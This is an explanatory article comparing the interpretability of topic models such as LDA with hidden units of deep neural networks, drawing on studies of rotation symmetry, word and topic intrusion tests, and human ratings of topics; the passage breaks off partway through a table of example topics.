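# Are topic models more interpretable than deep neural networks?

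## What is a topic, what is a hidden state, and what does the claim say?

A topic model is a statistical model that explains each document in a collection as a mixture of a fixed number of topics. A topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary, meaning that it assigns every word a probability and the probabilities sum to one. Scholars in the social sciences and humanities use topic models to survey collections too large to read, such as political speeches, news coverage and historical archives. They usually interpret a topic by its five to fifteen most probable words, so they would label a topic "genetics" if its list begins with "genome", "dna" and "genes".

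Deep neural networks also turn text into numbers. They pass it through many layers of simple numerical units, and training adjusts the connections between units until the output suits the task. Ordinary training doesn't require the numbers in the middle layers to match ideas that a person could name. Many papers therefore describe topic models as interpretable and deep networks as black boxes. Here, "interpretable" means that a person can look at one part of a model and correctly say in ordinary words what it stands for.

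### How latent Dirichlet allocation generates a document

Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, set out what became the standard classical topic model, LDA for short. They wrote it as a generative process, an imaginary procedure for producing documents. Nobody supposes that authors write this way. The procedure matters because an algorithm can start from real documents and work back to the topics that plausibly produced them. For a model with k topics and a vocabulary of V words, it runs as follows:

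1. Draw the document's topic proportions, θ. These are k non-negative numbers that sum to one, and they come from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of that kind.
2. For each word position in the document, draw one topic at random, using θ as the probabilities.
3. Draw the word for that position from the chosen topic. The topics sit in a table, β, with k rows and V columns, and each row holds one topic's word probabilities.

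The published process also draws the document's length at random, but nothing later depends on how the length is drawn. All documents in the collection share the same topics, but each has its own proportions. Because step 2 repeats at every position, one document can mix several topics. A simple clustering model instead draws one topic for the whole document.

Take a vocabulary of four words and a model with two topics. Topic 1 looks medical and topic 2 looks fiscal. Suppose step 1 has given a document the proportions 0.7 and 0.3. The probability that any given position holds a particular word is then the sum, over topics, of the topic's share times the word's probability in that topic:

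p(w | θ, β) = Σ p(w | z, β) · p(z | θ), summed over topics z.

| Word | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Document (0.7 × topic 1 + 0.3 × topic 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.35 + 0.015 = 0.365 |
| patient | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.28 + 0.015 = 0.295 |
| tax | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.035 + 0.15 = 0.185 |
| budget | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.035 + 0.12 = 0.155 |

A 200-word document with these proportions would contain, on average, 73 uses of "doctor", 59 of "patient", 37 of "tax" and 31 of "budget". In the table, topic 2 contributes 0.15 of the 0.185 probability of "tax", so a "tax" in this document came from topic 2 with probability 0.81, even though topic 2 makes up only 30 percent of the document. Word order does not affect the probability of a text, which researchers call the bag-of-words assumption. Given these proportions, "doctor tax" and "tax doctor" both have probability 0.365 × 0.185, or about 0.068.

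Only the words are visible, so the fitting algorithm has to infer the topics, each document's proportions and the topic behind each word. The number of possible ways to assign topics to words grows exponentially with the length of the text, so algorithms approximate the answer. *Introduction to Probabilistic Topic Models*, Blei's later overview for general readers, shows a 100-topic model fitted to 17,000 articles from the journal *Science*. The top words of one topic begin "human, genome, dna, genetic, genes". The algorithm received no subject labels or keywords, and a person chose the heading "Genetics" to describe that list.

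Blei's two texts differ on how far to trust that reading. In 2003 he and his co-authors wrote in a footnote that they used the word "topics" to exploit intuitions about text, and that they made "no epistemological claims" about these variables beyond their use in representing probability distributions. In a footnote to the overview, Blei wrote that the topics that emerge "are interpretable for almost any collection that is analyzed", but he cited no test of this claim.

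### Hidden states and hidden units

A hidden state is the vector of numbers that a neural network computes at an intermediate layer. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, give the definition for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. At step t the network combines the vector for the current word, x_t, with its own previous hidden state to compute a new one:

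h_t = RNN(x_t, h_{t−1}).

Each h_t is a list of D numbers, and each coordinate is called a hidden unit, or neuron. To predict the next word, the network multiplies h_t by a matrix of weights to get a score for each word in the vocabulary, adds a constant to each score, and applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with an added memory cell that helps it carry information across long stretches of text. The transformers behind current language models are not recurrent, but they also compute a hidden state for each word at each layer.

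An LDA model and a network of this kind therefore both use a short list of numbers to assign a probability to every word. In LDA the numbers are shares, and each share belongs to one word list. The network's numbers are the values of its hidden units, which can be negative and need not add up to a fixed total.

Some hidden units track something recognizable. Strobelt and colleagues point to earlier work in which selected units of a language model tracked open parentheses or the start of a web address. Other units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, a single unit might be active on legal phrases, river names and dates. Joh and Yu (2026) write in *Beyond Top Words* that neurons are often polysemantic. One influential explanation they name is superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has units.

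### Models that combine the two

Neural topic models use a neural network to fit topics. *A Survey on Neural Topic Models* (Wu, Nguyen and Luu, 2024) describes the common design, in which an encoder network turns a document's word counts into topic proportions, and a decoder rebuilds the counts from those proportions and a table of topics. Like LDA, these models output weighted word lists and topic proportions that sum to one.

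Embedding clustering starts from an embedding, a vector that a pretrained network assigns to a text so that similar texts lie close together. BERTopic (Grootendorst, 2022) embeds each document, compresses the vectors, groups them into clusters, and describes each cluster by the words that are frequent in it and rare elsewhere. Joh and Yu left BERTopic out of a benchmark on topic proportions because it finds clusters of documents and does not estimate the mixture of topics in each document.

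A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state or an embedding as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Each direction is a feature, and its strength on a given input is a single number. Joh and Yu trained such networks on document vectors with 4,096 coordinates, using up to 20,480 features, of which between 4 and 512 were active for any one document. The features do not come with word lists. Girrbach and Akata (2025), who argue in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* that the method amounts to a topic model for embeddings, had to fit a separate table of word probabilities afterwards to show each feature as a list of words.

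### The claim and the evidence its proponents cite

Zaheer and Smola (2017) draw the contrast most sharply, in an abstract titled *Latent LSTM Allocation*. They wrote that recurrent networks such as LSTMs are powerful tools for sequences but "lack interpretability" and need many parameters. Topic models such as LDA uncover hidden structure in a document collection but lack "the same strong predictive power as deep models". Zaheer, Ahmed and Smola (2017) worded the conference version, also titled *Latent LSTM Allocation*, differently and focused on models of user behavior. They wrote that the LSTM's large number of parameters makes it "uninterpretable", while their own combination of the two models is "highly interpretable".

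Having many parameters is a weak reason to call a model unreadable. An LDA model with k topics and a vocabulary of V words has k + kV parameters, so one with 100 topics and 10,000 words has 1,000,100. People can still read it because they look at about ten words per topic and ignore the rest. Any advantage topics have must come from how the parameters are arranged and whether the other words can safely be ignored.

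Members of the same group repeated the claim twice within two years. Zheng, Zaheer and colleagues (2017), in *State Space LSTM Models with Particle MCMC Inference*, wrote without citing a source that the hidden states of recurrent networks are "often hard to interpret" because the function that updates them is complex. Zaheer, Ahmed and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering Hidden Structure in Sequence Data via Threading Recurrent Models*, called the representation "generally uninterpretable and inaccessible" to humans and recommended LDA and its relatives where interpretability matters most. They cited the LSTMVis paper by Strobelt and colleagues, which presents a visualization tool and makes no comparison with topics. Its abstract says that earlier researchers, looking at hidden states over time, had noticed "some interpretable patterns but also significant noise". Zaheer and colleagues also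 left the plain LSTM out of their experiments, on the ground that the trade-off from the 2017 paper still held.

Recent authors outside the group repeat the claim just as briefly. *Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) says that LDA has interpretable components "by design" and that the reasoning of large language models remains opaque. It cites no test of whether people read either one correctly. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026), by Freyaldenhoven, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, calls the topic model "easy to interpret". Wu and colleagues describe a topic as something that "represents an interpretable semantic concept", which makes the claim almost true by definition.

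This habit is older than the 2017 papers. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Gerrish, Blei and colleagues observed that practitioners "typically assume" that the space of topics is meaningful, and said that this assumption needed quantitative evaluation.

Freyaldenhoven proves that if documents really do come from a topic model with K topics, and the word embeddings reproduce how much each pair of words co-occurs beyond chance, then the average of a document's word embeddings is an invertible linear function of its topic proportions. The average needs only K − 1 coordinates, which is one in the four-word example. "Doctor" and "patient" get numbers of one sign, "tax" and "budget" get numbers of the other, and the document's average changes linearly with the share of topic 1. Under these assumptions the vector holds exactly the same information as the proportions, so a reader who prefers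 the proportions prefers them for their form. Real text fits a topic model only roughly, so the proof does not fully apply to the hidden states of a large network.

### Three comparisons that share one sentence

The claim "topic models are more interpretable than deep networks" can compare three different pairs of things, and evidence about one pair is often of little use for judging the others.

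The narrowest reading of the claim compares one topic with one hidden unit. Both can be shown to a person as a list of words, so the same test can be used for both. *Combining LSTM and Latent Topic Modeling for Mortality Prediction* (2017) describes an early attempt. The researchers expected each hidden node of their encoder to represent a cohesive topic, and they examined the words with the highest weights for each node. The words predicted mortality individually but shared no theme, and constraints meant to make the result more like LDA did not noticeably help. This is evidence that those nodes were not interpretable as topics, but the researchers were judging their own word lists. They had also trained the network to predict deaths, whereas LDA is fitted to words that occur together, so some of the difference may come from the training goal rather than the kind of model.

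Comparing a whole topic model with a whole network is harder, because the two seldom do the same job. *Neural Topic Modeling with Large Language Models in the Loop* (2024) locates a topic model's interpretability in the topics of the collection and the topic proportions of each document, and a reader needs both to be sound. With a network, the reader usually wants an explanation of a prediction. *Predicting In-game Actions from Interviews of NBA Players* (2019) used LDA topics to interpret the predictions of its deep networks. The researchers reasoned that LDA could replace the "uninterpretable" network if it predicted equally well, but added that in most text-based prediction tasks it does not. Someone who switches to the topic model because it is easier to read may therefore get an explanation of a worse predictor.

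The combined model of 2017 shows how easy it is to confuse these two readings. In the version that Zheng and colleagues write out, a softmax turns an LSTM's hidden state into the topic proportions for the next step, and the model draws a topic from them and then a word from that topic. The word lists are as readable as LDA's, but the LSTM's hidden units are no easier to name than those of an ordinary LSTM. "Highly interpretable" fairly describes the topics in such a model, but not the LSTM that sets their proportions.

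The remaining comparison, between classical and neural topic models, does not involve hidden states, since both kinds of model give the reader word lists. Bai and colleagues say that the neural versions gained flexibility "often at the cost of interpretability and transparency". *Enhancing Topic Interpretability for Neural Topic Modeling through Topic-wise Contrastive Learning* (2024) attributes the problem to the approximations that neural models need in place of LDA's Dirichlet distribution, which favors topics concentrated on few words. Some automatic scores favor neural models, however. Grootendorst compared methods by coherence, which estimates how well a topic's top words go together from how often they co-occur. On a standard collection of newsgroup posts, BERTopic averaged 0.166 and LDA 0.058. Grootendorst called such scores only an indication, because users may judge the same topic's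 coherence differently.

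## Why might topics be easier to read than hidden units?

People who prefer topics to hidden units rarely spell out why, but the definitions of the two suggest an argument with four premises:

1. A topic consists of probabilities for words that readers already know. A hidden unit in a middle layer is a bare number with no word attached to it.
2. Topic proportions and word probabilities are never negative, so a topic can only add to the probability of a word. Hidden units and their weights can take either sign, so one unit can cancel another.
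3. A typical topic model has between 50 and 200 topics, and a person can look through all of them. A layer of a language model may have thousands of units, many of them polysemantic.
4. A topic model computes word probabilities directly from its topics. Someone who reads the topics therefore reads the model's own working parts and does not need a second tool to guess at them afterwards.

The argument also depends on the word lists making sense, and nothing in the mathematics of LDA ensures that they will. In *Topic Modeling and Digital Humanities*, Blei explains that the lists look like topics because words that often occur together tend to be about the same subject. But words can also occur together for other reasons. Murdock (2019), in *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers*, fitted a 200-topic model to the books that Charles Darwin recorded reading. The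 top words of the second most common topic begin "circumstance, prove, observation, observe, render". Murdock concluded that this topic tracks a way of writing about empirical results rather than a subject.

The difference in sign matters because it determines whether a reader can divide credit for a word among topics or hidden units. In the four-word example, topic 2 supplied 81 percent of the probability of "tax". Now suppose that three hidden units contribute +5, −4 and +1 to a network's score for "tax", for a total of 2. The first unit supplies 250 percent of the total, but a reader learns very little from that percentage. Looking at one unit alone is misleading when another unit cancels most of its effect.

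Some hidden units can be linked to words. In a language model's last layer, the output weights show which words' scores a given unit raises most. Units in earlier layers have no such weights and affect the output only through the layers that follow.

### Rotating a linear layer

It is also unclear whether a single unit is the right thing to read. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, explain the problem with a two-layer network that has no nonlinear step. Its output is f(x) = W₂W₁x, and its hidden state is W₁x. Take any rotation O, a matrix that turns the space without stretching it. Multiply the hidden state by O and the output weights by the inverse of O, and the two changes cancel:

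f(x) = W₂O⁻¹OW₁x = W₂W₁x.

Suppose the network has two hidden units. Unit A is large for medical documents and unit B for fiscal ones, and the network uses A as its score for "doctor" and B as its score for "tax". A rotation by 45 degrees replaces A and B with C = (A − B)/√2 and D = (A + B)/√2. With matching output weights, the network computes the same scores, (C + D)/√2 for "doctor" and (D − C)/√2 for "tax".

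| Document | A | B | C | D | Score for "doctor" | Score for "tax" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 3 | 1 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 3 | 1 |
| Fiscal | 1 | 3 | −1.41 | 2.83 | 1 | 3 |
| Half and half | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.83 | 2 | 2 |

The two networks give the same scores for every document, but only one has a unit for medicine. In the other, D is the same for all three documents, and C measures which subject dominates. C is still fairly easy to describe because the rotation is a convenient 45 degrees. In a layer of 1,000 units, a random rotation turns each unit into a blend of all 1,000. Training that scores only the output does not favor the readable version.

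*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) names two parts of real networks that have no *privileged basis*, meaning that the architecture singles out no particular set of axes. These are word embeddings and the transformer's residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. Brown and colleagues cite evidence that some features of the residual stream line up with single coordinates anyway, so the argument shows only that such alignment isn't guaranteed.

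### What an elementwise nonlinearity changes

Most hidden layers apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In the table, ReLU leaves A and B unchanged because all their values are positive, but it turns the fiscal document's C from −1.41 into 0. The fiscal document then has the same hidden state as the half-and-half one. Later layers must give both documents the same output, so the rotated network no longer computes the same function as the original.

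Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes to a network's hidden units the next layer can undo. For a nonlinearity σ, they looked for every invertible matrix M that has a partner N such that σ(Mh) = Nσ(h) for all hidden states h, so that the next layer only has to undo N. With no nonlinearity, every invertible matrix qualifies. With ReLU, only matrices that reorder the units and multiply them by positive numbers qualify. With the sigmoid, which squeezes each unit into the range from 0 to 1, only reorderings qualify. The changes allowed under ReLU and the sigmoid never mix units, so each unit keeps its identity.

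Brown and colleagues checked this on an image classifier with 92 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They applied a random rotation to its first layer, froze that layer and retrained the rest, then did the same to each later layer in turn. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and accuracy fell about as much as when the frozen layers had random weights.

A hidden unit can matter to a network's computation without matching an idea that a person would recognize. *Network Dissection* (2017) tested this by rotating the 256 units of one layer in an image network and counting the distinct human concepts that matched a unit. If readable concepts lay in most directions, rotation would leave the count unchanged. Single units were more interpretable than random combinations of units, as Godfrey and colleagues report. When Godfrey and colleagues repeated the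 test on networks with no activation function at the end of the layer, rotation did not reduce interpretability. The advantage of single units therefore seems to come from the nonlinearity, at least in image networks.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that networks with one nonlinear hidden layer can still compute the same function from different hidden states, by adding, duplicating or scaling features. For instance, a network can hold two copies of one unit and give each copy half of the original output weight. Networks trained from different random starts also end up with different units. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of such networks and matched each unit in one with a unit in the other as well as they could. Wider networks matched hardly any better than narrower ones. At all but the narrowest widths,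 two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones.

### Why nobody can rotate a topic

LDA combines its topics linearly, so they could be rotated in the same way if the model's parameters could take any value. Rotating the medical and fiscal topics by 45 degrees would give a "topic" in which "doctor" has probability 0.32 and "tax" has probability −0.32. Its four entries sum to zero, so it isn't a probability distribution and can't be an LDA topic.

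Topic models don't allow negative numbers, and this affects topics roughly as ReLU affects hidden units. The constraint also lets a reader interpret each topic directly. Blei and colleagues picture documents as points inside a figure whose corners are the topics. Each corner is a possible document that draws every word from a single topic. A reader can imagine that document, whereas a single hidden unit has no such counterpart.

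The constraint does not fully determine the topics. If every document contains at least 20 percent of each of two topics, a model can replace them with 80/20 and 20/80 blends, adjust the proportions and produce the same word probabilities. It can also get the same probabilities by splitting one topic into two identical ones and dividing its share between them.

### Which kinds of transparency topics have

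Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that many papers call a model interpretable without defining the word. Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc interpretation, which covers explanations that people produce afterwards and need not show how the model works. Transparency has three senses, which apply to topics too, although Lipton was writing about models that predict labels, and mainly about the claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks.

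| Sense of transparency | What it requires | LDA with 100 topics and 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | A person can work through every calculation in reasonable time | No for the whole model; yes for one word in one document |
| Decomposability | Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation | Yes, provided that each topic has a meaning |
| Algorithmic transparency | People understand how training behaves, for example that it reaches a unique solution | No |

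This LDA model has 1,000,100 parameters, and Lipton writes that few people would suggest a human could contemplate a thousand at once. Still, computing the probability of one word in one document takes only 100 multiplications and a sum, and most of the terms are close to zero when a few topics dominate the document. A person with a calculator could do this in a few minutes, but could not work through one prediction of a large language model in a lifetime.

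LDA fails on algorithmic transparency because the usual fitting methods give results that depend on where they start. Murdock fitted *The Origin of Species* to the same 200 topics many times, and the results fell into eight clusters, each with a different leading topic. In one cluster the leading topic was about pigeons, and in the largest its top words included "development", "creation" and "geological".

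The case for topics therefore depends on decomposability. LDA meets much of this requirement by design, because its inputs are word counts, which are easy to understand, and every number in its topic table is a word's probability within a topic. But each topic is only a numbered row in that table, so the explanation is complete only if the row as a whole means something to a reader.

Lipton calls showing a topic by its top words "itself a post-hoc interpretation", which undercuts the premise that people read the model's working parts. The model computes with all 10,000 probabilities in a topic's row, but the reader sees ten of them, usually without the numbers. Hidden units are working parts too, but they differ from topics because a topic's row translates into words exactly. The list of top words and the topic's label are summaries that can be wrong. Lipton adds that deep networks have a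 clear advantage over linear models in post-hoc interpretation, because people can visualize or verbalize the rich representations that the networks learn.

The premise also fails for BERTopic and sparse autoencoders, whose word lists come from a separate later step.

### How much of a topic a ten-word list leaves out

In the model of Darwin's reading, Murdock found that it took between 300 and 600 words to reach half of a topic's probability. The most common topic took 530. Its top ten words are "theory, physical, facts, philosophy, phenomena, views, argument, study, conditions, changes". If the probabilities fell in proportion to one over a word's rank, a common pattern in word counts, those ten words would hold only about 21 percent of the topic's probability.

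A short list can still give the right impression. Murdock read all 530 words and found that most were abstract, like the first ten, with a few, such as "religious" and "theological", that the short list did not suggest.

A list of a topic's most frequent words can hide half of the topic. To see whole topics at once, Schmidt (2013), in *Words Alone*, treated about 11,000 nineteenth-century voyages as texts and each day's latitude and longitude as a word, then plotted the topics on a map. One topic in a nine-topic model combined whaling from Hawaii with unrelated shipping between the American east coast and England. Seven of its ten most frequent points lay on the Atlantic route and none lay in the whaling grounds. Schmidt wrote that he might have labeled it "transatlantic shipping" based on those ten points. Another topic seemed to be about the Gulf of Mexico, but its points stretched from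 New York to Rio de Janeiro.

The whaling example also suggests that having few topics doesn't necessarily make a model easier to read. In a 25-topic model of the same voyages, six topics each matched a major whaling ground. The nine-topic model had to combine unlike things, much as a network does when it has more features than units. Fewer topics take less time to read, but some of them may be as polysemantic as a hidden unit.

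Schmidt found the same problem in text. He fitted 125 topics to about 3,500 articles from a journal of literary studies, and one topic's list of top words began "grant state twain language foreign bs teachers". He split the words assigned to this topic at 1959, the median year. Before then, the top words suggested land-grant universities, with the degrees "bs" and "ba" in third and fourth place. Afterwards, the topic was about Mark Twain, and the two degrees had dropped to 115th and 570th. Schmidt picked this topic as one of the worst and used the software's default settings, so the example doesn't show how often this problem occurs.

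The word lists that readers see also depend on how somebody prepares them. *Top2Vec* (2020) notes that a topic's most probable words are usually ones like "the", "and" and "it", so analysts often have to remove them to make the topics interpretable. The rule for ranking words also matters. *A Poisson convolution model for characterizing topical content* (2012) reports that only half the words in the five-word lists of a 100-topic LDA model were unique to one topic. It proposes a score that favors words that are both frequent in a topic and rare in others. Ranking the same model's words by this score made the lists more distinct, so readers would probably describe the topics differently even though the topics had not changed.

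### Do the labels do the work?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in the forum post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that a probabilistic model without labels is no easier to interpret than a neural network. He takes interpreting a model to mean connecting its internal quantities to things in the world. His example is a small probabilistic model of a wet sidewalk. The season affects both the rain and the sprinkler, either of which can wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The model looks easy to interpret because its parts have names such as "season" and "rain", but the mathematics never uses those names. The model would behave identically if the names were replaced with random strings or the same equations were used for sleep quality.

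Wentworth does not discuss LDA, but the objection also applies to it. LDA does not use headings such as "Genetics" in its computation, and Blei and colleagues represent each word as a list of zeros with a single one at that word's position in the vocabulary. If somebody swapped every word for a code number, LDA would fit exactly the same topics, but nobody could read them.

However, the objection is weaker for topics than for the sidewalk model. One commenter answered Wentworth that variables have labels because the data have labels, which is true of the columns in a topic table. The column for "doctor" counts a particular string of letters, and anyone can check it against the text. A modeler who calls a variable "season" has to show that it tracks the season, but LDA's word columns need no such proof. Only the topics lack names, so the model with 1,000,100 parameters has 100 topics to name.

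Another commenter on Wentworth's post argued that the comparison depends on size. If a probabilistic model needs 5 unlabeled parameters and a neural network needs 5,000 for the same task, the network is plainly harder to interpret. If the model needs a trillion and the network needs a quadrillion, nobody can interpret either, and calling one more interpretable is true but misleading. A further reply held that probabilistic models will usually need about as many parameters as deep learning, except where people already understand the process well or the data are so noisy that a simple model is enough. Topic models are small partly because they do less than a language model; for example, they ignore word order.

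A different reply separates two meanings of "interpretable". One is being able to trace how a model's parts combine to produce its output, and the commenter thought that logical and probabilistic models do much better here than neural networks. The other is knowing what each part refers to in the world, where the two kinds of model are more alike. In the four-word LDA example, anyone can trace the probability of "tax" back to the two topics, but this doesn't show whether the fiscal topic is really about public finance. To find out, researchers have to show people the topics or compare them with the documents.

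Wentworth and his critics also disagreed about whether a wrong label makes a part uninterpretable. One critic described a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. The critic called it interpretable because anyone can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in autumn. Wentworth called it uninterpretable because reading it as a tree detector is a mistake. The same question arises for Schmidt's Twain topic. His software ignored capital letters, so "grant" could come from "land-grant" or "Ulysses Grant". A reader who knows this can predict that an article about the president may score highly on a topic that seems to be about universities. The topic is therefore interpretable by the critic's standard, but by Wentworth's it is not interpretable as a topic about universities, because that label is wrong.

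## How is it tested whether people can interpret a topic?

Document collections don't come with an official list of topics, so researchers cannot check a fitted model against one. Before 2009, papers on topic models usually printed a few good-looking word lists or reported how well a model predicted new text. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang and colleagues instead gave people puzzles that should be easy only if the topics make sense. One puzzle tests the word lists, and the other tests the topic proportions.

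### Word intrusion

In the word intrusion test, researchers take a topic's five most probable words and add an intruder, a word with low probability in that topic and high probability in another. The low probability makes the intruder unlikely to fit the topic's theme, and the high probability elsewhere keeps people from picking it just because it is rare. The researchers shuffle the six words and ask people which one does not belong. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple". In "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", no word stands out, so people tend to guess.

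A topic's score, called model precision, is the share of people who find the intruder:

model precision = (people who picked the intruder) / (people who answered).

If six of eight people find it, precision is 6/8, or 0.75. People who guess at random would average 1/6, or about 0.17.

One topic from a model of *New York Times* articles had the words "committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis". Seven of the eight people picked "taxis" as the intruder, but it was a real topic word. At most one person found the true intruder, so precision was at most 1/8. That is lower than guessing would give on average, because the other four words fit together well and "taxis" stood out more than the intruder did. A reader could label this topic "legislation" and be right about most of the list. A low score can therefore mean that a topic has no theme, or that it has a clear theme and one stray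 word.

### Topic intrusion

The second puzzle tests whether people agree with the topics a model assigns to a document. Each person sees a document's title and first few sentences, along with four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three of the topics have the largest shares in that document. The fourth is an intruder, chosen at random from the topics with low shares, and the person has to find it.

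Chang and colleagues scored the answers with a measure called topic log odds. For each person, it takes the logarithm of the intruder's share in the document and subtracts the logarithm of the share of the topic that the person chose. The score is the average over all S people:

topic log odds = (1/S) · Σ [log θ(intruder) − log θ(chosen topic)].

A correct answer contributes zero, which is the best possible score. A wrong answer costs more when the model gave the chosen topic a larger share. Suppose eight people judge a document with these shares:

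| Topic shown | Share in the document | People who chose it | Contribution per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | log(0.01/0.50) = −3.91 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | log(0.01/0.25) = −3.22 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | log(0.01/0.10) = −2.30 |
| Intruder | 0.01 | 6 | 0 |

The total is −5.52, and dividing by eight gives −0.69. The score also depends on how small the intruder's share is. If the model had given the intruder a share of 0.0001, the same eight answers would have scored −1.84. A model that puts absent topics closer to zero therefore scores lower for the same human mistakes. *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017), which repeated the puzzle with five topic models, also reports the fraction of people who found the intruder. In this example, that fraction is 0.75 with either intruder share.

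People read only the opening of each document, while the model used all of it. Chang and colleagues considered this fair because newspaper and encyclopedia articles usually summarize themselves at the start. On a 50-topic LDA model, the Wikipedia article "Lindy Hop", about a dance, scored close to zero. The article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce, had one of the lowest scores.

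### The 2009 experiment and its result

Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing, an older method, estimates each document's topic proportions separately, without assuming a pattern across documents. LDA assumes that these proportions follow a Dirichlet distribution, which makes them nearly independent of each other. The correlated topic model allows some topics to tend to appear together, so a document about genetics can be more likely to also discuss disease.

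They fitted each kind of model with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles, which gave nine models and 900 topics for each collection. They first removed proper nouns, because early trials had required too much encyclopedic knowledge. They then posted the puzzles on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Eight people did each set of ten puzzles, and each person was paid between 7 and 15 cents per set.

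Before fitting the models, the researchers set aside a fifth of each collection to test the models' predictions. They measured the probability that a model gave to the words in these unseen documents, and the average rank of those words when the model sorted the whole vocabulary from most to least probable. A lower rank is better.

| Collection | Topics | LDA | Correlated topic model | Probabilistic latent semantic indexing |
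|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 50 | 784 | 789 | 796 |
| *New York Times* | 100 | 778 | 762 | 785 |
| *New York Times* | 150 | 777 | 756 | 770 |
| Wikipedia | 50 | 962 | 937 | 976 |
| Wikipedia | 100 | 936 | 880 | 952 |
| Wikipedia | 150 | 930 | 852 | 945 |

The correlated topic model had the best rank in five of the six settings but the best probability in only three, so its lead in prediction was inconsistent.

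The correlated topic model did worst with people. LDA had the highest precision in most settings, and both LDA and the older method generally beat the correlated topic model on topic intrusion. Among the nine models for each collection, those that gave unseen text a higher probability tended to have lower precision. Chang and colleagues suggested that as topics become more fine-grained, they become less useful to people.

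It makes sense that a model's prediction score may not reflect how well people can interpret its topics. Models with different topics can produce the same word probabilities, as with the 80/20 blends described earlier, and they then get the same score.

Mimno, Wallach and colleagues (2011) found a weaker version of this pattern in *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models*. They altered LDA so that words that often appear in the same documents would tend to land in the same topic. Plain LDA eventually predicted unseen text better, but experts marked 16.5 percent of its topics as bad, compared with 13.5 percent for the altered model. That difference was not statistically significant.

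Chang and colleagues also offered another explanation for the correlated topic model's poor showing. Intruders come from other topics, which in this model may be closely related. "Patient", for example, would be hard to spot as an intruder in a list of genetics words. The model could therefore have scored poorly because its puzzles were harder, even if its topics were no worse.

Later evidence suggests that this effect exists but is small. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) tested word intrusion on six kinds of topic model fitted to 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals. People found the intruder less often when its meaning was closer to the topic's words, but the correlation was −0.145, which accounts for about 2 percent of the variation. Correcting for it did not change the order of the models. The correlated topic model was not among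 the six, so the correction might have mattered more in 2009.

The 2009 study compared topic models only with one another. LDA's precision was roughly 0.8, far above the 0.17 expected from guessing, which supports the claim that many topics are readable. Showing that topics are more readable than hidden units would require scoring hidden units on the same test, and the study included no deep network. Researchers have since used intrusion tests on neural representations too, including word embeddings.

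The trend comes from nine models per collection, all of them topic models. It shows that better prediction can go with less readable topics, but it gives no basis for estimating how readable deep networks are, even if they predict text better than any topic model.

### Asking people to rate a topic

A more direct method is to show people a topic and ask how good it is. In *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010) had nine people rate 237 LDA topics from news articles and books on a scale from 1 ("useless") to 3 ("useful"). Raters were instructed to consider whether they could easily give the topic a short label and whether they could imagine using it to search for documents on a subject.

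All nine raters gave a 3 to a list that began "steam engine valve cylinder pressure piston" and a 1 to "soon short longer carried rest turned raised filled turn allowed". Newman and colleagues stressed that the useless topics came from stable word patterns in the texts and were not accidents of fitting. The raters largely agreed with each other. On average, one person's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the median of the others' for news and 0.82 for books, where 1 would mean the same ordering.

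Mimno and colleagues used a stricter test, in which two experts from the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke rated 148 topics from a 500-topic model of medical research abstracts. The experts saw thirty words per topic, along with common phrases and the titles of related grants and papers. A research topic counted as good only if its documents also matched the idea its words suggested.

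The experts rated 90 topics (61 percent) good, 21 intermediate and 37 (25 percent) bad. No expert rated a topic good that another rated bad. The experts had picked topics within their own field, so the share of good topics in the whole model could differ.

Ratings and word intrusion usually agree about how interpretable a model is as a whole. *Machine Reading Tea Leaves* (Lau, Newman and Baldwin, 2014) collected ratings for the topics from the 2009 study. When the scores were averaged within each of the nine models for a collection, the two methods' scores correlated at 0.90 on Wikipedia and 0.915 on the *New York Times*.

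They can disagree sharply about a single topic, however. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, ran both tests on the same topics. Their rating scale offered "not very related", "somewhat related" and "very related", and they advised raters to ask themselves what the group of words was about. These four topics came from *New York Times* articles:

| Some of the topic's top words | Average rating (1 to 3) | People who found the intruder |
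|---|---|---|
| city, mayor, state, officials, county, governor | 2.53 | 100% |
| condolences, mourns, heartfelt, deepest, esteemed | 2.60 | 23% |
| bedroom, bath, taxes, year, market, listed, kitchen, broker | 2.00 | 23% |
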